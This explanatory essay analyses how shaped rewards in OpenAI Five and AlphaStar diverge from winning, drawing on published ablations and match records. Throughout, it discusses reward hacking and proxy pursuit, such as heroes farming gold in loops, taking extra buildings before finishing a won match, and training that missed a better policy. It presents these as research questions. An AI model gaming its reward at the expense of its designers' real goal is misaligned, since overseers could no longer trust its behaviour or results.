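Some of the added rewards come close to being potential-based, though others do not. The rewards for health and for damage to buildings follow changes in the state of the game, as a potential-based reward does. Team spirit and subtracting the opponents' average reward do no harm by themselves, because a weighted mix of potentials is itself a potential.

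A hero keeps the reward it got for earning gold even if it later spends the gold or loses it by dying. If it earns 300 gold, loses 300 and earns 300 again, it has no more gold than it had the first time, but it has collected 3.6 in reward instead of 1.8. Like the bicycle riding in a circle, the hero can collect reward repeatedly without making progress. The separate penalty of 1 for dying makes this loop less rewarding, but losing the gold does not itself reduce the reward.

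A designer could avoid the problem with spending by basing the potential on all the gold a hero has ever earned. The hero would then lose all its reward for gold at the end of the match. OpenAI's reward has no such deduction, which is why farming can be worth so much compared with winning.

As the game goes on, the time factor shrinks every reward except the one for winning or losing, so an outer tower earns 1.35 if it falls in the tenth minute and 0.49 if it falls in the thirtieth. An agent that maximized this reward would have a reason to attack early even when waiting gave it a better chance of winning.

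Potentials may change over time under some conditions. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out that the earlier proofs assumed fixed potentials, but Grześ notes that later work relaxed this assumption. The designer has to shrink the potential itself, though, not just the added rewards. A team that took the tower in the tenth minute would then gradually lose 0.86 in reward over the next twenty minutes as the tower's potential fell from 1.35 to 0.49.

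**The missing discount.** OpenAI's building rewards have the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ in front of the first term. The difference from the correct formula is

[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] = (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

So leaving out γ gives the agent an extra reward at every step, in proportion to the potential it holds. For a barracks with its full weight of 6, the extra reward is about 0.43 a minute at the final horizon of 840 seconds and 2 a minute at a horizon of 180 seconds. This gives the agent another reason to take buildings early.

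When the match ends, a team keeps the reward for the towers and barracks it has destroyed and has lost no reward for its own buildings that are still standing. The final potential is therefore not zero, and it is higher after a crushing win than a narrow one, so the team is in effect rewarded for its margin of victory.

Suppose that at minute 30 a team can destroy the enemy's ancient immediately or spend 20 seconds taking a barracks first. Finishing immediately earns each hero about 6.1. With the long horizon, taking the barracks first earns about 7.2, of which 1.3 comes from the barracks. With a horizon of 180 seconds, it still earns more, at 6.6 compared with 6.1. An agent that maximized this reward would take the barracks even if doing so added a risk of almost 10% of losing the match, whereas farming gold stops being worthwhile at an added risk of 2% or 3%. Extra buildings are therefore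 a more promising thing to look for than extra gold when OpenAI Five plays from a won position.

The conditions have to hold together, because correcting only the last state would create a new problem. With γ still missing, a team would receive 6 for a barracks now and lose 6 at the end of the match. Discounting makes the later loss count for less, so the team would gain by delaying the end.

Even an added reward that met all of these conditions would not quite make winning the agent's only goal. The theorem preserves the best policies for the original reward, which for OpenAI Five is a discounted win. At a horizon of 840 seconds, a certain win in twenty minutes is worth 1.2 of its nominal 5. A gamble with a 65% chance of winning within a minute and a 35% chance of losing is worth about 1.4. The best policy for the discounted win therefore takes the gamble, although an agent that maximized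 only its chance of winning would wait.

### AlphaStar's two pulls towards human play

AlphaStar doesn't discount the match result, so the result doesn't favour quick gambles in this way. However, AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards break the conditions because they don't cancel out by the end of the game. An agent that closely matched its sampled strategy ends with a higher total reward than one that didn't, even if both win.

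How much this matters depends on the weight of the pseudo-reward. A win counts +1 and a loss −1, so each additional percentage point of win probability adds 0.02 to the expected reward. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing one building in the human build order lowers the agent's pseudo-reward by 0.1. If the human order wins 50% of games and the altered one 54%, the change adds 0.08 from extra wins but loses 0.1 in pseudo-reward. The highest-scoring policy therefore keeps the human order, even though that order wins less often. The altered order would score higher only if it won more than 55% of games.

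The pseudo-rewards apply only when the agent has a strategy statistic (z) to follow. Vinyals and colleagues also trained AlphaStar without one, so an ideal learner could follow human strategies when given a z and play only to win otherwise. The pseudo-rewards would then leave the best policy for playing without a z unchanged, though a real network may not separate the two cases cleanly.

The KL penalty remains in force without a z. It depends on the agent's action probabilities, not on the states it passes through, so no choice of Φ can reproduce it. For a single decision, the policy that best balances the expected result against the penalty has a simple form:

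p(a) ∝ q(a) · exp(R(a)/β).

Here q(a) is the probability that the human-imitating network gives to action a, R(a) is the expected match result after that action, and β is the strength of the penalty. For example, an agent might choose between building a second base (the nexus) and a second gateway, with human probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the nexus leads to a win in 50% of games and the gateway in 55%, the expected results are 0 and 0.1. Without the penalty, the best policy always builds the gateway. With β = 0.1, also chosen for illustration, it builds the gateway only 54% of the time. If the gateway led to a win in 75% of games, the policy would build it 98% of the time.

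So the penalty mostly affects choices between strategies of similar strength, where it favours the more human one. It never disappears, however long training lasts. An AlphaStar agent that sometimes chose a slightly weaker human opening could be playing as its training objective required, and that choice alone would not show that it valued resembling humans.

### From the best policy to the trained one

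Klassen notes that the same cancellation holds for any policy, so one that falls slightly short of the best without shaping falls short by the same amount with it. But the theorem only compares policies and doesn't establish which one training will find. Many different policies can be nearly as good as the best, and shaping may influence which of them the agent learns.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied learners that keep a Q-value, an estimate of the return, for each action in each state. He showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on their learning as including the potentials in their initial Q-values. The potentials therefore act as initial estimates, which experience then corrects.

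Experience can correct the agent's initial value estimates only in situations it meets often enough. If the designer's potential overrates gold, the agent may keep overrating it in rare situations. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used neural networks and a different family of methods, so Wiewiora's result does not apply to them exactly, but the concern is still relevant. A hero might learn to farm whenever no enemy is near, because this helped early in training, and keep doing so in an unusual late-game position where it should attack. This would be retained proxy behaviour, and it could arise even from a reward that met every condition of the theorem.

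Unsafe rewards can also be harmless. In the three-state example, the flat bonus changes the best route only if it exceeds about 2.1. With a bonus of 1, going straight to the goal earns 10, while going back and forth forever earns 5.3. Ng and colleagues' converse means that a reward outside their formula can mislead an agent in some environment, but that environment may not be Dota 2. OpenAI once penalized its agent by mistake for reaching level 25, which also broke the rule, and the agent still beat amateur teams. Gold, towers and kills usually help a team win, so in most positions the same action may be best for both the shaped reward and the result.

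For the three-state example, we can calculate how large a bonus must be to become harmful in a few lines of arithmetic. Nobody can do the same calculation for a whole match of Dota 2, because it would require knowing the best policy under each version of the reward.

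## Training runs in which the rewards were changed

Nobody can calculate the best policy for a whole match, but a developer can train an agent under a different reward and see how it turns out. OpenAI and DeepMind both did this several times, mostly to learn which parts of their training systems were worth keeping. They usually reported the new agent's strength, and only occasionally its behavior. Strength is only indirect evidence about the three hypotheses, because a reward may shape what an agent pursues even if the agent could learn without it.

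### Dota 2 agents rewarded only for winning

OpenAI first tried this in the one-against-one version of Dota 2, where it rewarded an agent only for winning or losing. Its 2017 bot for that version was normally also rewarded for basic quantities such as health and last hits, according to *More on Dota 2* (2017). The agent without these extra rewards learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway, whereas OpenAI's learning curves were usually smooth. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the agent still reached the level of semi-professional players, with a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for its best one-against-one bot.

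The agents behind those two ratings differed in more than their reward. The best bot had a separate model for its opening moves, and OpenAI had coached it between matches, for instance by adding an item to its training games after a professional beat it with that item. OpenAI does not report giving the win-only agent the same help. The one-against-one game is also an easy test of learning from results alone. Judging by OpenAI's list of ways in which people beat the bot, a player could win by killing the other hero twice or by destroying a tower, so kills and towers are close to being the win condition itself. The result also comes quickly, since the bot could destroy the tower of an undefended lane in under ten minutes.

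Berner and colleagues later repeated the experiment on a small scale in the full five-hero game. They rewarded only the result and used a horizon of one hour, compared with 180 seconds in the run with shaped reward. With the longer horizon, a victory half an hour away keeps about 61% of its weight instead of almost none.

The win-only agent reached a rating of 155. On the same scale, a random agent scores 0, a hand-written bot that beats beginners but not amateurs scores about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat Team OG scores 254. Berner and colleagues were surprised that the win-only agent consistently beat the hand-written bot. However, it needed far more training games than the agent with shaped reward.

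The ratings of 70 and 155 probably do not share a scale, so the second win-only agent's higher rating does not show that it was stronger. OpenAI computed the early ratings from games among its one-against-one bots. For the later ones, it used a fixed pool of 83 reference agents in the five-hero game and set random play to 0. A rating of 70 meant semi-professional strength on the early scale, while a bot that loses to amateurs is rated about 100 on the later one.

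Berner and colleagues also watched games from the five-hero experiment and thought that the win-only agent played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. Slow learning from results would produce this pattern. Only about the last 34 seconds of a match contain the result, so the value function first learns to judge positions close to the end, and its estimates then spread backwards to earlier positions. During training, the agent therefore gets useful feedback on a fight in the fortieth minute long before it gets any on a last hit in the second minute. The weak opening probably means that the agent had not finished learning, rather than that it valued gold less than a good player should.

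The coordinated fights are more useful for judging what an agent pursues. The win-only agent received no reward for the gold and experience that kills bring, but it still learned to fight as a group. Group fighting, which OpenAI Five was known for, is therefore not by itself evidence that an agent is pursuing shaped reward.

A win-only agent would also be a good baseline. A tester could take an early version of the shaped-reward agent, also rated about 155, and put both agents in front of an exposed ancient. If only the shaped-reward agent stopped to destroy barracks first, the added rewards would be the most likely cause. But the two existing runs differ in horizon as well as reward, so the tester would need a third run, with shaped reward and a one-hour horizon, to separate the two effects. Berner and colleagues left the study of win-only rewards to future work.

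### Sharing rewards within the team

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI also trained agents with different fixed values of team spirit (τ), the parameter that sets how much of its teammates' reward each hero receives. They counted how many updates each agent needed to reach a given rating. Agents with τ = 0 were the fastest to reach ratings up to about 125, but those with τ = 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. This fits OpenAI's reason for starting with a low τ, which was to speed up early learning.

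Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to do best later in training but did not test this. The ablations covered roughly the first week of training at an eighth of Rerun's scale, and a rating of 175 is far below the champion version's 254. OpenAI could not afford to repeat every experiment. In four runs with identical settings, the ratings differed by about 2 points, so small rating differences between values of τ are weak evidence that one value is better than another.

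Rerun looks like a test of the conjecture. OpenAI raised its team spirit (τ) from 0.3 to 0.8 in about the second week and planned to go on to 1, but stopped the run after about two months because Rerun was already winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun had used a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five. Surpassing OpenAI Five therefore required neither full team spirit nor a horizon of 840 seconds, since Rerun's horizon never exceeded 360 seconds.

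However, the two agents differed in much more than these settings. OpenAI Five was trained through ten months of changes to the game, its inputs and its network. More than twenty times, the developers used a set of techniques they called surgery to carry over its learned skills. Rerun was trained on the final version from the start. Berner and colleagues attribute OpenAI Five's lower peak skill to this history, and nobody trained a second Rerun with τ = 1 for comparison.

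With Rerun's final horizon, a win ten minutes away was worth 0.94 out of a nominal 5, compared with 2.4 for OpenAI Five. A perfect maximizer of Rerun's return would have given less weight to distant wins than a perfect maximizer of OpenAI Five's, and would have been slightly less likely to sacrifice itself for a teammate. Rerun still won almost every game between them, presumably because the two agents' training histories mattered more than their reward weights. So a higher win rate doesn't show that an agent pursues winning more strongly.

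Rerun also had trouble with one item, the Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. The agent's TrueSkill fell when its heroes began to use the Rapier. When OpenAI repeated the training with the item banned, the rating kept rising. The original OpenAI Five had not had this problem, and Berner and colleagues suggest that team spirit was the reason. OpenAI had added the Rapier to the original run only after raising τ to 1. At a lower τ, losing such a valuable item could make a hero's reward vary too widely for the value function to predict.

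That explanation is plausible, but the original agent had also been training for five months when it first encountered the Rapier. The developers could have tested the idea by repeating the run with τ = 1 and the item allowed. Both the reward per game and the rating fell, so the agent was not giving up wins for shaped reward. If it had been using the Rapier to gain reward in ways that made it win less, its reward would have risen while its rating fell.

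### An improvement that training missed

In another accident, winning and the added rewards did diverge. OpenAI's brief experiment with a visible τ had left 128 learned numbers in the network that were the same in every game. When a team member debugging a failed surgery set them to zero, the altered agent beat the unaltered one in about 55% of games.

The change was mathematically simple. The network joins the real observations, gᵣ, to the 128 constants, E, and passes both to a layer that computes

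Wᵣgᵣ + W_E E + B,

where the W's are learned weights and B is a learned list of offsets. The last two terms are the same in every situation. Setting E to zero therefore gives the network no new information and no ability that it could not have had before. Training could have produced exactly the same agent by subtracting W_E E from B. A slightly better player was within reach, and training did not find it.

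Berner and colleagues believe this happened because the shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate rose. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's parameters to raise the expected return, so it does not favor a change that wins more games but leaves the return the same. If their explanation is right, the training signal had stopped distinguishing better winning play from worse, at least for this one kind of change. This is the most direct published evidence from either project about the gap between the reward and the goal.

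This could easily happen. Each hero receives 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, so an agent that wins 55% of its games earns an average of 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5 per hero per game from results, before discounting, while an evenly matched agent averages 0. In the thirtieth minute, a hero receives 0.5 for about 390 gold, and its gold rewards over half an hour can total around 55. The altered agent may have lost half a point elsewhere, for example by farming a little less. Alternatively, its total reward may have risen by half a point without anyone noticing, in which case the signal was present but faint.

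This one anecdote doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. Berner and colleagues do not state how many games they played, and a 55% win rate is two standard errors above even only after about 400 games. On OpenAI's scale, that win rate corresponds to a lead of little more than one TrueSkill point, which is less than the difference between two runs with identical settings. The 128 numbers are also a tiny and unusual part of a network with 159 million parameters. When the team moved them in random directions instead, the agent always got worse.

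The optimizer may also have missed the improvement because the agents between the original and the altered one were all worse. In that case, training in small steps would never have reached the altered agent, even with a reward for winning alone. OpenAI could have checked this by shrinking the 128 numbers in stages and measuring the win rate and the shaped reward at each stage. A steadily rising win rate with a flat shaped reward would support OpenAI's explanation.

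The finding is about the training signal and doesn't settle what the agent itself pursues. An agent that pursues the win but slightly misjudges which fights to take could have improved when the rewards changed, and so could an agent that pursues the shaped rewards or one that acts from a bundle of habits. The finding does weaken one argument for the first hypothesis, namely that ten months of training must have removed any difference between pursuing shaped reward and pursuing the win, because training can remove only differences that affect the return.

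### Longer horizons, old habits and a bug

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI made several copies of an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training each copy with a different horizon. They then had each copy play against the original agent. Copies with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest horizon tested, which was between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. The researchers concluded that their method could learn to pursue rewards that far in the future.

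The agent may have played better with a longer horizon because it gave more weight to winning, or because it gave more weight to later shaped rewards. If a fight raises the chance of a win ten minutes later by ten percentage points, it is worth 28 gold to each hero at a horizon of 3 minutes, about 150 gold at 6 minutes and about 330 at 12. But a longer horizon also gives more weight to towers that will fall in five minutes and to the gold that a stronger hero will earn later. An agent that pursued only shaped rewards should therefore also play better with a longer horizon, because most of what it collects helps it win. Lengthening the horizon for the match result alone would have separated the two effects. DeepMind's training system could have done this easily because it had separate value functions, whereas OpenAI's added all rewards together before estimating their value.

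The habit of moving around one lane as a group of five supports a similar conclusion. Berner and colleagues call it a "large local minimum", a way of playing that is worse than the best available but better than any small variation on it. A hero that left the group to farm another lane would probably lose reward at first, even if the team would eventually do better with its heroes spread out. Berner and colleagues tried to break the habit with random lane assignments, but in a later ablation, agents trained without them became about as strong as agents trained with them, and they acknowledged that the measure may have been unnecessary.

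OpenAI objected to the grouping because it earned less reward in the long term, so even an agent that perfectly maximized the shaped reward would have given it up. The habit was a failure to maximize the reward, which fits the third hypothesis better than the second. Grouping can also be useful, and OpenAI lists an attack by all five heroes among the advanced strategies that its agent learned later. The ablation measured strength and did not record whether the agents without lane assignments ever got stuck in one lane, so it is unclear whether they outgrew the habit or never formed it.

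OpenAI also worried about a persistent habit involving the monster Roshan. Early in training, the heroes were too weak to fight it, and the developers expected them to learn to avoid it and to keep doing so once they were strong enough. So they set Roshan's health at random in each training game, sometimes close to zero, to let weak heroes discover that killing it was worthwhile. Avoiding Roshan forever would have served no objective, since it would have lost the agent both reward and games, but the developers thought it likely enough to redesign the training games.

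The bug that penalized heroes for reaching level 25 was an unplanned change to the reward. OpenAI Five played well despite this badly flawed reward. In *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user Jsevillamol (2021) saw this as a small piece of evidence against the common worry that strong optimization turns minor errors in a reward into major failures. Jsevillamol called the example "Hardly conclusive" and proposed deliberately distorting rewards to find out when behaviour breaks down.

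The caution is justified because OpenAI's chart compares the faulty code with a version in which it had fixed several problems at once, including rare crashes. The effect of the penalty alone is therefore unknown. A hero gains experience when enemy creeps or heroes die near it, so it could avoid level 25 only by keeping its distance from them late in the match or by making sure that the match ended first, which would have looked like excellent play. If heroes at level 24 had stayed away from dying creeps, they would have been following the faulty reward even though it made them weaker, but OpenAI published no observations of this kind.

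OpenAI used a special reward to teach its one-against-one bot creep blocking, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, so that the two sides meet closer to its own tower, where it is safer. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and it learned creep blocking without the special reward. Evidently a behaviour can come from a dedicated reward in one agent and from its usefulness in another. But the episode does not show that the second agent blocked in order to win. It presumably still received OpenAI's other shaped rewards, so it may have learned to block because blocking leads to more last hits.

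### AlphaStar with and without human data

In DeepMind's main experiment of this kind, Vinyals and colleagues removed AlphaStar's sources of human data one after another. They used a simplified setting with one map, only the Protoss race, a shorter training run and none of the agents that search for weaknesses. They measured strength in Elo, a rating scale similar to TrueSkill, and rated a bot that never acts at 0.

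| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| StarCraft II's own bot, "very easy" setting | 418 |
| StarCraft II's own bot, "elite" setting | 603 |
| Imitation of humans only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy statistic (z) as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar played worse than the game's very easy bot. An agent that started from human play and then trained without a penalty for departing from it gained only 84 points over pure imitation. Adding that penalty, known as the KL penalty, gained another 380. In theory, the penalty can only move the best policy away from the one that wins most. In practice, it made the agent win much more, apparently because the agent kept trying the full variety of human strategies instead of settling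 early on a few. A reward or penalty can therefore improve an imperfect learner even if it would distort the behaviour of a perfect one.

The last step, which introduced the sampled strategies, added 140 points. DeepMind did not separate the effect of the information in z from that of the pseudo-rewards for following it, so the pseudo-rewards' own contribution remains unknown.

All of these numbers measure strength. If human strategies are good, they would have made an agent stronger whether it used them as a means to winning or had come to value resembling humans. DeepMind could have learned more about the agent's aims by taking the strongest agent, removing the penalty and the pseudo-rewards, and continuing to train it on game results alone. Human habits that disappeared quickly would have been making it lose games, while those that remained would have been either useful or harmless.

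DeepMind did train 17 agents that would have suited a test of whether agents pursue the win or the added reward. Each kept a single hand-picked z throughout its training, for example one that calls for flying units early in the game. DeepMind played them against the main agents to check that the main agents could cope with unusual strategies, and it reported how many of the 17 could still beat the main agents. It did not report whether they ever gave up their strategy when the opponent could counter it.

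Later work on a much simpler problem supports the view that human data mainly helped AlphaStar to find good play. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. *NFQ2.0* (2025) describes five training runs without the usual shaping term for the pole's distance from upright. With that term, good policies had appeared by the 70th attempt. Without it, learning was much slower on average, and one run learned nothing because it never reached the upright position in 300 attempts. The other four improved quickly after reaching it once. Showing the agent one successful demonstration also solved the problem. Shaping and demonstrations both seem to help here by bringing the agent to a position where it can learn from the real reward.

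### Letting wins choose the rewards

DeepMind had earlier tried a way of tying added rewards to the result. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The game awards points for various events, such as capturing a flag. An agent's reward at time t was

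rₜ = w(ρₜ),

where ρₜ stands for the points it has just received and w for the agent's private valuation of them. One agent might value a capture highly and care little about tagging, or shooting, an opponent, while another has the opposite priorities.

The researchers trained 30 such agents together. Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much of its own reward as possible. Meanwhile, an outer process compared the agents' results, replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones, and made small random changes to the copies' valuations. An agent that valued tagging so highly that it neglected the flag would lose games and be replaced, along with its valuation. The outer process therefore kept the rewards that led to wins, though no agent was rewarded directly for winning.

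The resulting agents beat strong human players. Agents with rewards tuned by hand levelled off below that standard, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The best agents also had a new kind of memory and trained against varied opponents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards. OpenAI had moderate success in Dota 2 with agents rewarded only for winning. One likely reason for the different result is that beginners in Capture the Flag rarely score, and Jaderberg and colleagues decided tied matches at random, so early results would have been mostly noise.

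This outer selection would have caught the improvement that OpenAI found by accident, because selecting agents by their wins favours the one that wins 55% of its games, even when both earn the same shaped reward. OpenAI's developers did something similar by hand. When they decided whether to keep a change to τ or the horizon, they watched TrueSkill, which depends only on wins. They never adjusted the weights on gold and towers systematically in this way.

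Evolving the rewards brings the training signal closer to the designer's goal, but the agent itself may still pursue something else. In Capture the Flag, the inner process still trained every agent to collect points, and a valuation of those points survived if it led to wins under the training conditions, regardless of what it might lead to elsewhere. Jaderberg and colleagues did find that some habits were temporary. Midway through training, their agents learned to follow a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they later stopped doing so, while defence of the home base became more common. The researchers did not establish whether the habit faded because the valuations had changed or because the agents had found something better.

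*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests the limits of choosing rewards by their results in MiniGrid, a set of small puzzle worlds. In earlier work, the same researchers had given agents a hand-designed reward for satisfying artificial needs, along with an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task, although solving it would have earned more. The new study instead used a search to choose the rewards, varying needs tied to four events: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it, and opening or closing a door. The researchers then added a free reset action that the search had not included. Agents with one of the selected rewards did worse than agents that had received only the reward for the task. The search had evidently removed rewards that failed while it ran, but it gave no protection against a new shortcut.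 This suggests that in Dota 2, even reward weights chosen for their win rate could mislead an agent in positions unlike those it trained on.

### Withdrawing a reward during training

OpenAI changed τ and the horizon during training but kept rewarding the agent for gold and towers until training ended. It could instead have reduced those rewards to zero once the agent was strong, continued training on the game's result alone, and compared the agent's behaviour in won positions before and after the change.

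*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines which guarantees for potential-based shaping survive when the shaping function changes during learning. If the added rewards are withdrawn completely, the best policy is clear, because only the reward for winning remains at the end, but it is uncertain what the network keeps from the earlier stages. *Action Shaping* (2026) examines a correction added to the agent's actions during training. The correction shrinks as the policy absorbs it, and by the time it is gone, the network produces the same effect without it. Similarly, what an agent learns from a reward for gold may remain after that reward is removed.

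The result would depend on how much a habit reduces the chance of winning or delays the win. Suppose OpenAI Five had learned to destroy a barracks before attacking an exposed ancient. If this gave the opponents time to recover and win even 2% of such games, training on results would discourage it. If the position was completely safe, only discounting would discourage it. With the final horizon of 840 seconds, a 20-second delay lowers the value of a certain win from 5 to about 4.88, which is a small difference compared with the ordinary variation between games. AlphaStar does not discount the result, so its training would not discourage a harmless habit of this kind at all, and the habit could persist through any amount of further training for the win.

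## How the agents played against people

Both agents played many human opponents, so those matches are a natural place to look for habits like these. Berner and colleagues caution that OpenAI Five's style is hard to analyse rigorously and "likely influenced by our shaped reward function", but they don't trace any particular habit to the reward. The remaining evidence is their general description of the style, the match records, and comments from people who played or watched.

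### From early fights to gathering gold

Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to building up resources. If it gained an early advantage, it could win in under 20 minutes. If its opponents avoided fighting, it fell behind, had no way to recover, and lost, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions still relied on group fights and pressed hard when well ahead, but they avoided fights and gathered gold when behind.

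Fights bring gold, experience and towers, so the early style could be a sign of pursuing proxies. But farming brings gold too, so an agent pursuing shaped reward would fight only when that earned more reward than farming. Taking an outer tower earns each hero a reward of 2.25 before time weighting, the same as for 375 gold, or about 38 seconds of farming at 600 gold a minute. Such an agent should go back to farming if the opponents refuse to fight and the attack drags on. OpenAI Five instead fell far behind in gold, so it was doing badly in terms of both shaped reward and winning.

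Self-play is a simpler explanation. In most training games the agent played against a copy of itself, which also tended to fight, so it rarely met a team that avoided fights. The later change of style doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing the win or the shaped reward, because a team that is behind tends to lose fights, and losing them reduces both its reward and its chance of winning. The change is evidence only against the crudest form of the third hypothesis, that the agent had a fixed habit of fighting in every situation.

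### Short wins and long losses

Berner and colleagues list 24 matches against strong human players between June 2018 and April 2019, of which OpenAI Five won 19.

| Result for OpenAI Five | Matches | Median length | Longer than 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, opponents surrendered | 9 | 24:29 | 0 |
| Other wins | 10 | 31:33 | 3 |
| Loss | 5 | 45:44 | 5 |

The agent won all 16 matches that ended within 35 minutes but only three of the eight longer ones. At first sight, this fits an agent that collected early rewards well but couldn't turn them into a victory.

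OpenAI Five's wins were shorter than its losses partly because human teams sometimes surrendered, while OpenAI Five never did. But the wins without a surrender were still typically 14 minutes shorter than the losses. The count of nine surrenders may also be too low. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes a match in which the agent began taking barracks after 17 minutes and the humans soon conceded, yet the list marks neither match against OG as a surrender. Some of the listed lengths may be copying errors, since 31:33 appears three times and 20:51 twice.

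OpenAI Five lost five of the listed matches, all in August 2018. It won all 12 listed matches after that month, including three that lasted more than 35 minutes. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training, and reported that the final version beat the August version in 99.9% of games. OpenAI rewarded mostly the same things throughout, so the shaped reward cannot explain the losses on its own.

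One change to the reward might have mattered, though. In June 2018 the time factor still reduced the reward for winning, so a perfect maximizer of that reward would have tried to win quickly and given less weight to winning long games. OpenAI later exempted the result from the time factor, but Berner and colleagues' dated list of changes omits adjustments to the reward weights, so the August agent may have trained under either rule.

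The horizon might also have contributed, since OpenAI lengthened it during training, though it again published no dates. With a short horizon, an agent gives almost no weight to how strong its heroes will be in twenty minutes. But gold earns reward immediately whatever the horizon, so a short horizon by itself doesn't favour fighting over farming.

One rule of the early matches favoured fighting. Each hero had its own courier, a unit that carries items from the shop, and enemies could not kill it. OpenAI explains in *The International 2018* (2018) that these couriers kept bringing healing items, so the heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. The company says this led to the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle". Constant attack may therefore have been good play under the rules the agent trained with.

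OpenAI switched to the normal single courier only six days before the agent played two matches at The International, the game's world championship. The agent lost both, but OpenAI did not blame the switch. The agent's other three losses in August came under the old courier rule, so the switch cannot explain them. In one of those earlier losses, the audience had chosen the heroes.

OpenAI Five lost both of its matches at The International, though it kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. The Brazilian team paiN Gaming won the first after 52 minutes (Synced, 2018), and a team of Chinese star players won the second after 45. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explains that kill counts can be misleading because killing a rich, important hero brings more gold than killing a weak support, a hero that mainly helps its teammates,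 and gold determines how fast a team grows stronger.

If OpenAI Five spent too much effort on weak supports, as that explanation suggests, it was not following its reward very well. Its reward for a kill came from the gold and experience gained, so killing them was worth less even to an agent pursuing those rewards instead of the win. PC Gamer also reports that both human teams amused themselves by trapping the agent's heroes in positions it had not learned to escape. Being stuck earns nothing under any of the rewards, so it is better evidence that the agent faced unfamiliar situations than that it pursued the wrong goal.

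A more suspicious habit in the paiN match was the agent's frequent interest in the monster Roshan, which spectators found odd. The Aegis that Roshan drops gives every hero as much reward as 830 gold, so an agent pursuing the added rewards would go well out of its way for it. But the Aegis also helps to win fights, and because OpenAI had randomized Roshan's health in training, the agent sometimes found Roshan almost dead. It could have learned to check on Roshan because doing so was often worthwhile in training, and kept checking in real matches, where Roshan always starts at full strength. That would be a kind of retained proxy behaviour, though caused by the training games as much as by the reward.

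### What beat it in the Arena

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, in the OpenAI Five Arena, to find out whether people could beat it reliably. The agent did not learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team faced the same opponent. Berner and colleagues counted 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the games, and 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times.

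The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some immediately after the teams had chosen their heroes. Without those, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The abandoned games barely affect the estimate of the agent's strength, but they matter more for the study of its aims, since over 40% of its wins have no ending to examine.

Humans first beat the bots after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the winners, a professional team from Thailand called Alpha Red, took 45 minutes and also led in kills, 34 to 24. Some people accused the team of cheating.

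One team found a more repeatable strategy and won ten games, nearly a quarter of all the agent's losses. According to ONE Esports, its players avoided team fights, split up to attack along the lanes, and killed enemy creeps before they could approach the team's base. Berner and colleagues describe the same weakness in the early agent, which struggled when opponents wouldn't fight. The weakness remained after ten months of training.

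By failing to stop the split attacks, OpenAI Five presumably lost shaped reward as well as games, because losing a tower reduces a team's reward by as much as taking one increases it. An agent that pursued shaped reward therefore had good reason to answer the strategy, even though OpenAI Five's persistence looks at first like an attachment to fighting. The gold totals could test whether it was collecting rewards at the expense of winning. If it was ahead in gold in most of the ten games and lost anyway, it may have been. If it was behind, it was failing at both, most likely because it had seldom faced such an opponent in self-play.

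Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, drew a more favourable conclusion, telling GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. This was true for most players, and ten wins by one skilled team don't contradict it. OpenAI also said it would use the Arena games to study how much the agent relied on large-scale decisions and how much on snap judgement. That comes close to the question of whether the agent had a goal or a set of habits, which can't be settled by counting wins and losses.

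### Moves with two explanations

Some of OpenAI Five's choices look like deliberate sacrifices to win. In June 2018, it repeatedly gave up its own safe lane, where a team can farm with the least danger, to take control of the enemy's safe lane. Professionals had adopted this strategy only a few years earlier. Blitz, a professional commentator, told OpenAI that he had learned it only after eight years of play.

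The shaped reward favoured the same exchange. Because the training system subtracted the opponents' average reward, a team gained as much from denying the enemy 300 gold as from earning 300 itself. Giving up a safe lane worth 300 gold a minute therefore reduced the team's own gold but raised its reward whenever the enemy lost more than that.

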